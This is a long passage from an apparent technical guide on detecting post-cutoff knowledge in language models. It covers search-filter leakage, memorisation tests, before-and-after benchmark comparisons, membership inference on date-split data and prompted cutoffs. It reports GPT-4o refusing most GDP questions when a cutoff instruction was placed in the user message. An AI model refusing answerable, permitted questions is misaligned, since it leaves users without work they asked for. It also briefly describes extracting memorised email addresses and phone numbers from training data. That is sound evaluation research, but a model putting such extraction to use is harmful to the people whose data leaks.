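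The app and the API can also run different models. In February 2026, AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service* reported that DeepSeek was testing a new model on its website and app while the API stayed on version 3.2. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Expands Context Tenfold as Zhipu Rolls Out New Model* (2026) reported that the upgraded model also had more recent knowledge. A fact that appeared in the app's output but not the API's could easily have come from the newer model's training.

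Even within one app, the model that answers may not be the one the user chose. According to Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, some questions to Claude Fable 5 and its successors go to Opus 5 instead, for safety reasons. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, old conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. A saved conversation from that time can therefore contain answers from two models with different cutoffs.

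### Why date filters let later information through

Retrieval is a common source of post-cutoff claims, even in tests that are supposed to exclude them. In the leaked-share experiment by Zhang and colleagues, search accounted for almost all the leakage on questions too recent for the models to have memorised. Forecasting tests on past events often let the forecaster search the live web through a filter meant to return only pages from before *R*, the date when the forecaster's information is supposed to end.

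*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* explains why these filters are unreliable. Publishers update pages without changing the publication date. Pages also carry comments, advertisements and sidebars that are newer than the article. Sometimes the search engine can't determine when a page first appeared. For example, the researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result was listed as being from January 14 but highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

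The order of the results can leak information too. A search engine ranks old pages with today's software, which reflects what later became important. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, a prominent result was an article about how the US Electoral College works. That page is relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous during the pandemic.

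The researchers can't prove that later events caused these rankings, because nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine. But if they are right, a model could make a good prediction because of which pages it received. Every sentence on those pages would still be old, so an audit of dated claims would find nothing. The suggested remedy is a simple keyword search or a ranking model from before *R*, which would probably return less useful results.

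A filter that deletes pages obviously containing later information will miss some leaks, and it can also make the remaining evidence unrepresentative. A deleted page may have pointed to the wrong outcome before it was updated. A real forecaster would have read that earlier version and perhaps been misled by it, so removing the page makes the test too easy.

### How often the filters fail

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* measured the problem on 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose outcomes became known between 2021 and 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries. The researchers ran these on Google and DuckDuckGo, using each engine's date filter to exclude pages dated after the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from each engine, for a total of 38,879 from Google and 34,454 from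 DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

The model gpt-oss-120b then scored each page from 0 to 4 for how much its later information revealed about the answer. The scoring instructions include a made-up question about whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024, with a date limit of January 15, 2021. The last two columns of the table show the share of real questions with at least one page at that score or higher.

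| Score | Meaning | Made-up example | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing later, or nothing relevant | A 2024 copyright notice | – | – |
| 1 | On the topic but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | A strong hint or part of the answer | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
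| 4 | The answer itself | A 2024 register shows that X has ratified and Y is not eligible to | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people labelled 134 pages to check the model's scores. When 0 and 1 were counted as the same score, the model's scores matched theirs exactly on 76.1% of pages, and most mismatches were between neighbouring scores. This level of agreement is good enough to show that leakage is widespread, but the exact leakage percentages are less certain.

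The shares are high partly because each question had about 100 pages that could leak. About a third of all pages contained some later information, but far fewer gave away the answer. In a subset of 93 questions that each had at least one page scoring 4, an average of 4.8 pages per question scored 3 or 4. A forecasting system that reads ten pages per question would therefore encounter serious leaks less often than the table suggests, although a search engine may well rank the most revealing pages near the top.

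The researchers also used those 93 questions to test how much the leaks matter. All were yes-or-no and opened in 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. The researchers had it forecast each question several times with different groups of pages from Google. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

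With no pages, the model's average score was 0.244. Pages without leaks barely changed it (0.242), but pages rated 3 or 4 reduced it to 0.108. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of search on these questions thus came from later information. The researchers had chosen questions whose search results included the answer, so the effect would be smaller across all questions. The same model also rated the pages and made the forecasts, and it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

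The researchers traced individual leaks to four causes. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A tracking database first published in 2017 passed the filter, but its owners had since added launches up to 2023. A 2016 article also passed. Its text contained nothing new, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

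In a third case, the date on the page was wrong. The page gave 2020 as its last update but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A system that checked the printed date would have let the page through.

The fourth cause of leaks was an event's absence from a later page. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of their conflicts up to 2025. The timeline listed no such war, so a model could infer that the answer was no. This leak was easier to catch than the others because the page's URL contained the date June 2025.

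As expected, searches with older date limits let through more later information. On Google, 46.3% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 26.6% for 2025. The researchers recommend searching stored copies of the web instead, though they didn't test this. They note that one system, by the company FutureSearch, returns only stored pages but still orders them by Google's current ranking.

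### Separating memory from retrieved evidence

When a question's outcome predates the model's cutoff, the model can get later information from memory as well as from search. A fact-checker should judge a claim by the evidence available when someone made it. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* measured both sources of later information on the same collection of claims. Most of the claims predated the models' cutoffs, so the models could have learned from training data how those claims turned out.

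To test for memory, the researchers asked Qwen3-14B whether each of 2,554 claims was true, without giving it any evidence. They then replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders and asked again. They reasoned that if the model had been judging the content of the claims, its answers should have stayed roughly the same. If it had been recalling particular events, removing the names should have reduced its accuracy most on claims that were true and widely reported.

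Without the names, the model recognised only 13.1% of true claims, down from 42.1%, and rejected 93.7% of false claims, up from 84.6%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8% because it called nearly everything false, and about two thirds of the claims were false. Another model, phi-4, showed the same pattern.

Removing names also makes a claim harder to judge for reasons unrelated to memory. The researchers therefore repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Its recognition of true claims rose from 39.4% to 68.6% when names were removed. The researchers conclude that most of Qwen's fall came from losing the cues it used to recall outcomes.

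That conclusion is plausible, but GPT-2-XL is a weak control. It was right on 60.6% of the original claims, less than the 67.9% it would have got by calling them all false. A model that can barely do the task shows little about how missing names would affect a capable one. The masking also made some claims absurd. The software labelled COVID-19 as a person, so a true claim about a new Russian vaccine became a claim that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. Qwen went from complete confidence that the claim was true to complete confidence that it was false, which might have happened even if it had no memory of the vaccine.

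To test the effect of retrieved evidence, the researchers kept the model the same and changed only the pages it was given. Qwen received up to five pages per claim, drawn either from those dated on or before the day of the claim or from the whole collection. Across 2,513 claims, its accuracy was 78.2% with the earlier pages and 84.4% with pages from the whole collection, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding. Its accuracy with no pages was 75.3%, so the evidence clearly affected its answers.

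Much of that gain came from having any evidence at all. For 54% of the claims, the researchers found no page that they could date to before the claim, so the model had nothing to read in the restricted version. The gain was 9.0 points on these claims and 3.1 points on the rest, where both versions included evidence. The researchers treat 3.1 points as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the restricted version also left out earlier pages that they couldn't date.

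It is an upper limit only if the pages in the restricted version had not changed since publication. The researchers dated pages mainly by their addresses or by publication dates in their code, and both can stay the same after an edit. If some of the "earlier" pages contained later additions, the restricted version had leaks too, and the real effect of hindsight could be larger. An archived copy from before the claim would be safer evidence, since it preserves the text as it was. A later copy does not show when the page first appeared, so the researchers were right to exclude pages for which it was the only evidence.

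The gain from adding later pages also depends on the collection. Adding them made almost no difference in a second collection, QuanTemp++, where about 91% of the evidence already met the date limit.

Memory can also hide the effect of retrieval. The researchers trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representations of the claims and evidence, and adding the later pages didn't make it more accurate. When they limited how much information about the outcome it could draw from those representations, the later pages did help it recognise true claims, though the size of this effect varied a lot between runs. So if a model still answers correctly after a tool is removed, this doesn't prove that it had ignored the tool, because it may have had the information from both the tool and its memory.

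### The order of tests

The tester should first save the full input, because some of the evidence may soon disappear. This includes the system prompt, the conversation, any files, every tool call and the text of every page the tools returned. Page addresses alone aren't enough, since the pages may change. Some services make saving the input easier. For example, OpenAI's Agents API has let developers retrieve the messages and tool calls for a single turn since October 2026. The tester can then search the record for the claim, including paraphrases and translations, but the record may lack text that the provider inserts.

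The next step is to repeat the question several times without tools, each time in a new conversation with memory features off, because a model's answers vary. GPT-6 Astra users can't adjust this randomness or see the token probabilities, so they have to repeat the question to see how consistently the model gives an answer. If the claim disappears, a tool or the earlier conversation probably supplied it. Giving the model the saved pages one at a time can then show which page the claim came from.

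If the claim still appears, the tester should try a model with fixed weights. A downloaded copy is best because it has no hidden prompt from a provider, although the chat template may still insert a date. For a hosted model, a dated version name such as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" is much better than "chat-latest". If the claim appears in the app but not in the fixed version, the cause could be inserted text or a different model.

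If the fixed version also gives the claim, the tester can ask it about other facts from the same date. These should include prominent but unrelated news, and details of the same event that don't appear in any page or prompt in the record. A model that knows a wide range of news from that week almost certainly trained on text from that week or later, whereas one that knows only the one event may have read about it in hidden text. As in any quiz about a cutoff, failing to recall the other facts is weaker evidence than knowing them.

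Finally, the tester can give the original question to a model with an earlier cutoff, again without tools. If that model gives the same answer, either the answer was predictable or it became public earlier than the tester thought. The comparison works best if the two models have similar abilities.

### Weighing the explanations

These tests rarely eliminate every explanation but one. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine what remains:

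P(source | claim) = P(source) × P(claim | source) / Σ [ P(source) × P(claim | source) ].

P(source) is the prior, the probability of a source before considering the claim. P(claim | source) is the chance that the model would produce the claim if that were the source. The denominator sums over all the sources so that the resulting probabilities, the posteriors, add up to 1.

Suppose a model correctly names the head of a government agency who was appointed a month after the assumed cutoff. The tester has the model's original response, which rules out human editing, and has confirmed the name, which rules out invention. Three explanations remain: the model was trained on later text, it was given the name or retrieved it, or it made a guess, possibly an informed one. All the input numbers below are illustrative.

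| Source | Prior | Chance of the exact name | Posterior | Prior after checking the logs | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later training | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Supplied or retrieved | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Guess | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

For later training, the product is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. The products for the other two explanations are 0.27 and 0.006, and the total is 0.356, so the posterior for later training is 0.08 / 0.356, or about 0.22. Guessing starts as the most likely explanation, but its probability falls to about 0.02 because a guess would rarely produce the exact name.

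Now suppose that complete logs show no search and no mention of the name. The probability that something supplied the name falls to 0.01 rather than zero, because some text may be hidden. The example moves all of the lost probability to guessing, which makes it harder to conclude that the model trained on later text. Even so, the probability of later training rises to about 0.82.

This result depends on how hard the name was to guess. If the newspapers had already reduced the field to four equally likely candidates, the chance of a correct guess would be 0.25 instead of 0.01. Guessing would then be the most likely explanation, with a probability of about 0.71, and the probability of later training would fall to 0.26.

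A second question, about an unrelated event from the same week, can help. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 0.8 if the model had later training, 0.2 if hidden text supplied the first name, and 0.01 if the model guessed that name. Starting from the 0.82 in the table, a correct answer would raise the probability of later training to about 0.97, and a wrong one would lower it to about 0.50. This calculation, like the one for quiz scores, assumes that the answers are independent, in this case for any given source.

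Before the tester checks the logs, the most likely explanation is that the name is novel content the model copied from its input. If the logs rule out retrieval, memorisation becomes much more likely in this example, and the tester should suspect that the assumed cutoff is too early.

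## Comparing performance before and after the cutoff

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. It can raise a benchmark score even if nobody can identify which answers the model memorised. If the questions have dates, a tester can split them at the model's cutoff and compare accuracy on the two sides. The model could have memorised answers only to the older questions, so lower accuracy on the newer ones suggests that memorisation helped with the older ones. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

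### The drop and its margin of error

Suppose a model answers a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ older questions correctly, and a share *p*₂ of *n*₂ newer ones. The drop *d* and its standard error are

*d* = *p*₁ − *p*₂,

SE(*d*) = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ].

For example, a model that gets 60% of 400 older questions right and 50% of 100 newer ones has a drop of 10 points. The standard error is √(0.0006 + 0.0025), or 5.6 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1 to 21 points, so even a drop of this size could be due to chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small newer set. Doubling the number of older questions would reduce the standard error only to 5.3 points, while doubling the number of newer ones would reduce it to 4.3.

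As with quiz scores, this calculation assumes the problems are independent, so the true margin of error is wider if many of them come from the same contest.

### Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison on a larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They collected about 8,100 problems from Codeforces and 840 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a cutoff of September 2021.

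As well as comparing the two periods, they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a model had memorised solutions, it should do better on problems that appeared there more often, but only if the problems dated from before the cutoff. They used a regression to control for each problem's difficulty rating.

GPT-4 fitted this pattern on Codeforces. Before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. After the cutoff, there was no association (odds ratio 1.000, 95% interval 0.986 to 1.014). For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 2.5% before and 1.4% after, with overlapping intervals, so the evidence for that model is much weaker. All the intervals may be too narrow because the regression treats test cases as independent, although one faulty program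 can fail many of them at once.

On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the roughly 70 problems from after the cutoff. Because there were no successes to analyse, the regression could not show whether GitHub copies of a problem still affected performance.

### LiveCodeBench and its successors

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench*, an expandable benchmark of problems from programming contests. They labelled each problem with its contest date so that testers could score a model only on problems from after its cutoff. Where a developer gave no cutoff, they used the model's release date. The version in the paper had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, almost all from LeetCode and AtCoder. The score is the share of problems for which a generated program passes every test.

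DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of LeetCode's problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. GPT-4o's score dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, which matched its stated cutoff. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so the monthly scores are noisy, but other comparisons support contamination as the explanation. The scores of GPT-4-Turbo, whose cutoff came before the first problem in the set, did not change drastically over the same months, so the LeetCode problems had probably not become much harder. All the models' scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly stable, so DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o were not worse at new problems in general.

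This protection lasts only as long as the benchmark is updated. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, the latest version of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems and ends in April 2025. It therefore has no post-cutoff problems for models with later cutoffs. The last public set from LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder successor, covers July to September 2025. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, which test models on repairs to real software, are still adding tasks. Testers of a 2026 model can also apply LiveCodeBench Pro's procedure to contests held after that model's cutoff.

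Researchers still run the comparison on older models. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) chose GPT-4o because its cutoff falls in the middle of the period covered by the study's programming tasks. In Java, the model's pass rate was 52.0% on tasks from before the cutoff and 32.8% on later ones. In Scala, the rates were 35.8% and 21.6%, while in OCaml and Haskell they stayed low and stable. The researchers link this stability to the small amount of OCaml and Haskell code in training data. A low pass rate also has less room to fall, so its stability is weak evidence that the model memorised nothing.

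### How the wording of questions can hide a drop

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) showed that whether performance drops after the cutoff can depend on how the tester turns the same source material into questions. They started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions from theorems in the papers, each with a single definite answer that took more than five steps to reach. Another model removed trivial and duplicate questions, and people rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690, leaving 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers.

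They put these questions to eight models, two from each of four developers, without web search. Accuracy averaged 2.19 points *higher* after the cutoff than before it (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). They also tested recall of the papers more directly, by blanking out five meaningful terms in each abstract and having a model fill them in. They used 400 papers from their own set and the papers behind RealMath, an earlier benchmark. A language model judged the fill-in-the-blank answers. The table gives the change in accuracy for these tests and for a set of news questions.

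| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, physics | 8 | +0.4 to +5.9 |
| Written by a model, mathematics | 8 | −5.2 to +4.1 |
| Fill-in-the-blank, 400 of the same papers | 3 | −2.3 to −0.7 |
| Fill-in-the-blank, RealMath papers | 3 | −5.3 to −3.5 |
| News events from Wikipedia, original wording | 3 | −7.6 to −1.0 |
| News events from Wikipedia, reworded | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

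Each fill-in-the-blank test also had two automatic scores based on word overlap. Counting those, 17 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop.

The evidence for this contrast is limited. The interval around the 2.19-point rise was calculated as if eight models in two subjects gave 16 independent results, but all the models answered the same questions. If the newer physics questions happened to be easier, every model would have improved. The average rise was 3.6 points in physics and only 0.8 in mathematics. The drops on the 400 papers are also small. If the 2,000 blanks were split evenly at the cutoff, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and none of the three judged drops is much larger than that. The RealMath drops are larger, but they come from different models and papers.

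Zhang, Dev and colleagues tested whether rewriting problems could by itself remove a drop in performance after the cutoff. They had o4-mini disguise 400 LiveCodeBench problems by changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the algorithm. For example, an array of numbers might become a list of weights. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a drop on the original problems but no longer showed a clear one on the disguised versions.

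Rewording had a more mixed effect on the news questions. The drop for GPT-3.5-Turbo shrank from 2.65 points to 0.62, and GPT-4's 1.04-point drop became a 2.81-point rise. But GPT-4o-mini still dropped by 4.99 points, compared with 7.59 before. A remaining drop makes sense for questions about facts, since a model trained on reports of an event can often still answer a reworded question about it. A drop on news questions is also expected, because a model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff, so it isn't evidence of cheating. It is a problem only when the test is meant to measure something other than knowledge.

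The final experiment used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, a model with public training data, and 40 papers known to be in that data. For each paper, the researchers made a fill-in-the-blank question and a reasoning question. They then calculated influence scores, which estimate how much more probable an answer would become if a given document counted for slightly more in training:

influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f*ᵀ (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

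Here *f* is the log-probability of the answer, *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on document *z*, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The matrix *G* approximates the curvature of the loss, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Among 10,000 training documents, the source paper had the highest influence for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning questions. It was in the top three for 100% and 25%, respectively. The researchers take this as a sign that the blanked abstracts prompt recall and the reasoning questions mostly don't. Overlapping wording may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. A blanked abstract repeats most of the paper's text, and a document with nearly the same wording as the question is likely to get a high score whether or not the model recalled the answer.

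However, all 40 papers were in the training data, and the reasoning questions mostly failed to reveal this. Questions from contaminated sources can therefore show no drop in performance, as Zhang, Dev and colleagues themselves stress.

### Why a drop can appear without memorisation

Performance can drop after the cutoff even when a model has memorised nothing. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, as they would if answers had leaked into their training data. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to models having better background knowledge about events close to their cutoffs.

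Questions can also become harder or easier over time. In the Codeforces data, the median input in the test cases shown with a problem grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it, and Roberts and colleagues suspect that longer inputs are harder. Questions may have become easier in *Test of Time*, which suggests that the growing number of papers on arXiv includes more trivial ones. Such a change could hide a real effect of memorisation. A control model whose exposure is the same on both sides of the date can reveal it, as GPT-4-Turbo did for LeetCode.

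An error in the cutoff date usually makes the drop in performance look smaller. If the training data included a quarter of the questions that the tester counts as new, a true drop of 10 points would appear as 7.5. This is a risk for GPT-4, since OpenAI acknowledged training it on a small amount of data from after its stated cutoff.

Older duplicates have the same effect. Zhang, Dev and colleagues illustrate their rewrites with well-known exercises, such as finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target. If a contest sets a disguised version of one next month, the problem will have a new date but its solution will have been online for years.

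Topics also change over time, and even a text's vocabulary can reveal its date. These changes have caused the most trouble in research on membership inference.

### Membership inference on date-split texts

A membership inference attack is a method for deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. Many rely on unusually low surprise scores. To measure how well an attack works, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Since most developers keep their data private, researchers often choose the texts by date. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

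Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a program could separate these texts without any access to the model. One program looked for dates in each passage and labelled the passage a member if they all fell before 2023. Another, a bag-of-words classifier, learned from labelled examples which words were more common in each group. The table compares the best published attack on each set with the best program that never queried the model. The figures are the share of members correctly identified when the method wrongly labels at most the given share of non-members as members.

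| Members and non-members | Non-members wrongly labelled | Best published attack | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA: before 2017, after 2022 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| arXiv: all papers before March 2023, papers from March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv: February 2023, March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, the search for dates alone identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack. For the first arXiv comparison, checking whether a paper cited only work from before 2022 was enough. Narrowing the gap to one month made the groups much harder to separate, but they still differed. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released on March 14, or a label used in submissions to a conference with a March 8 deadline.

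The attacks might therefore have been detecting only the age of the text, not membership. *SoK* (2024), released in the same week, independently found that bag-of-words classifiers beat the attacks, and identified differences between members and non-members in six datasets.

One remedy is to split text by its order in training instead of by calendar date. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Pythia models, whose developers published the training data, its order and copies of the models saved during training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, text that a model saw before a given step has the same mix of dates and topics as text it saw later. *CheckMIABench* uses the models saved at step 97,000 and treats text used in training before that step as members and text used after it as non-members.

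They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers without access to the model scored between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected if the groups match. Six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than chance. Much of the attacks' earlier success probably came from differences between the groups of texts. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have since built attacks that work, but these require training many extra models for comparison.

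An average score near chance can also hide memorisation. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, repeated the WikiMIA test and got an AUC of 0.97 from a bag-of-words classifier. On a random split of the Pile, with no difference in dates, attacks based on sampled text did not add significantly to such a classifier's performance. Yet Pythia-6.9B had clearly memorised some documents. Maricato gave it the text just before an email address or phone number in 500 training documents and sampled 32 continuations of each. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number, which it did not produce after unrelated text.

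Researchers still use date-split sets, partly because they have few alternatives. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) used WikiMIA and an updated version, WikiMIA-24. It acknowledged that the update probably has the same flaw, but noted that few other benchmarks work with OpenAI's closed models. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) also used WikiMIA, along with a further update, WikiMIA-25. Other recent test sets have similar problems. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between members and non-members in most of those it checked. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) confirmed in simulations that such differences make an attack look stronger unless the analysis adjusts for them.

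Researchers who control a model's training do not need to rely on dates. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a benchmark whose makers added half of the problems from two mathematics competitions to a model's training data and held back the other half, so they knew exactly which problems the model had been trained on.

### Estimating how far leakage flatters a forecast

Forecasting tests on past events, which usually tell the model to ignore later knowledge, need more than a yes-or-no answer about leakage. Someone who has already run such a test wants to know how much of the score to discount. Zhang and Stadie developed a method for this. Let *m* be a model's average error on questions resolved before its cutoff, measured by the Brier score, and let *m*₀ be the error it would have made from legitimate information alone. The inflation from leakage, *B*, and the adjusted error are then

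*B* = *m*₀ − *m*,

adjusted error = *m* + *B*.

Nobody observes *m*₀, so the pre-cutoff scores are equally consistent with a skilled model with no leakage and a poor one with a lot. If the measured error is 0.15 and the worst possible error is 1, *B* could be anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions of the same kind would not narrow this range, so the tester needs information from outside the test.

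One way to measure leakage is to use a well-documented cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should change gradually with the date of the question, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. A sudden jump in error at the cutoff therefore measures leakage on questions resolved just before it. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. To estimate how much leakage inflates performance on older questions, the tester must also assume that the trend after the cutoff extends backwards, an assumption that failed on the researchers' programming data.

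The other source is a control model that could not have memorised any of the outcomes. The tester compares how much each model's error changes across the cutoff:

*B* = (change for the tested model) − (change for the control).

Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.14 on the older questions to 0.20 on the newer ones, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.21. The estimated inflation is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, so the adjusted error on the older questions is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. The two groups of questions must be comparable, or the tester must reweight them. As with quiz controls, the control's legitimate performance must also change with the date in the same way as the tested model's.

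Both methods assume that no information about outcomes after the cutoff reaches the model, so retrieval has to be off. They also measure only the net effect of leaked information, so any cases where it misleads the model can cancel out some of the benefit.

Zhang and Stadie also worked out which questions leakage should affect most. They assume that a leaked outcome pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the truth, by a fraction *w*. The remaining distance from the truth is then (1 − *w*) times what it was, and the squared error is (1 − *w*)² times the honest error *b*₀. The saving is

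*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*).

If an event happened and the honest forecast for it was 40%, the honest error is 0.6², or 0.36. A model pulled halfway to the truth forecasts 70%, which cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.09. If the honest forecast was 90%, even complete memorisation could reduce the error by only 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most when the outcome was surprising. One possible explanation for the results in *Test of Time* is that rewriting a question lowers *w* by making the memorised material harder to use.

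The researchers checked the method against a known answer by creating leakage themselves. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that the documents stated the outcomes for only one copy. Both copies therefore gained the same background knowledge, but only one could memorise the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

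The difference in error between the copies was close to zero for questions with no documents. It rose to about 0.01 with one document, 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the difference was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 for the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this general pattern but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the leaked outcomes.

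The jump at the artificial cutoff also appeared in the copy where it was expected, at 0.052 compared with 0.012 in the other. But the average inflation per question was only 0.024, about half the jump. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the model had learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff. A jump in a real model may also combine memorised answers with side effects of training, so Zhang and Stadie advise against treating its size as the amount by which each score is inflated. The experiment also added its documents after pre-training, and leakage during pre-training may have different effects.

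In a test of real models on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's advantage over models with later cutoffs fell by 0.090 at its own cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.095 at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model's advantage changed significantly at any of the other five dates tested.

The forecasting results were less clear. None of four leading models had a significant jump at its own cutoff relative to two control models. GPT-5.5 did show a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff relative to forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the outcomes were known, but that estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. The comparisons with no significant jump don't rule out leakage, because they could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11. In the experiment with planted answers, sixteen documents about a question had improved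 the score by only about 0.04.

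## Telling a model to ignore later knowledge

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* points out that few questions postdate a model's cutoff, and fewer still postdate the cutoffs of every model in a comparison. A prompted cutoff, which tells a model to answer as if it knew nothing from after a given date, would solve this problem if it worked. Researchers could then set the date to any past year and test a current model on decades of elections, share prices and economic data.

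The instruction can be as short as one sentence telling the model that today is some past date. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter version in their leakage audit, under which the model must not use any knowledge of events from the chosen date onward and must omit anything it can't confidently date.

Under either version, the later information stays in the model's parameters, so a correct answer can arise in several ways. Suppose a tester tells a model that it is December 2019 and asks whether a certain airline will make a loss in 2020. The model may recall the loss itself, which Zhang and Stadie call answer leakage. It may instead infer the loss from information about the pandemic, which is evidence leakage. Or it may reason from what was public in 2019, such as the airline's debts, and only this would show forecasting ability. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading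 agents, describes a case of evidence leakage in which a model named COVID-19 as a risk when reading company earnings calls from 2019.

### The GDP test

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for the US economic growth rate in each quarter from 1990 to 2023, all before the model's real cutoff of October 2023. They checked whether each answer was on the same side of 2.5% as the actual rate, a threshold that splits the quarters roughly in half. The model was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. Its answers for the later quarters were off by an average of 0.05 percentage points, which is far too accurate for a forecast. In a separate test without the instruction, it was right for only 40% of the quarters after its real cutoff.

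The 40% figure is weak evidence because it comes from at most six quarters. Over the same period, the model was right every time about whether growth had risen or fallen.

The result for the years after 2010 is based on more data, but it depends on where the researchers put the instruction. The 98.0% comes from putting it only in the system prompt. When they repeated it in the user's message, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69% of the other 13. With the instruction only in the user's message, it refused 32 times and was right for 67% of the remaining 18.

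Putting the instruction in the user's message did not always help. In another test, the researchers asked for the closing level of the S&P 500 share index on each day and told the model to use nothing from after the day before. Its answers were off by 0.81% on average, compared with 0.61% without the instruction. The model most likely still relied on memory, because it got the direction of the daily change right 70% of the time, compared with 54% for days after its real cutoff, for which the researchers supplied the two previous closing levels. The small error alone does not show this, since the index usually moves little in a day and the error for those later days was only 0.64%.

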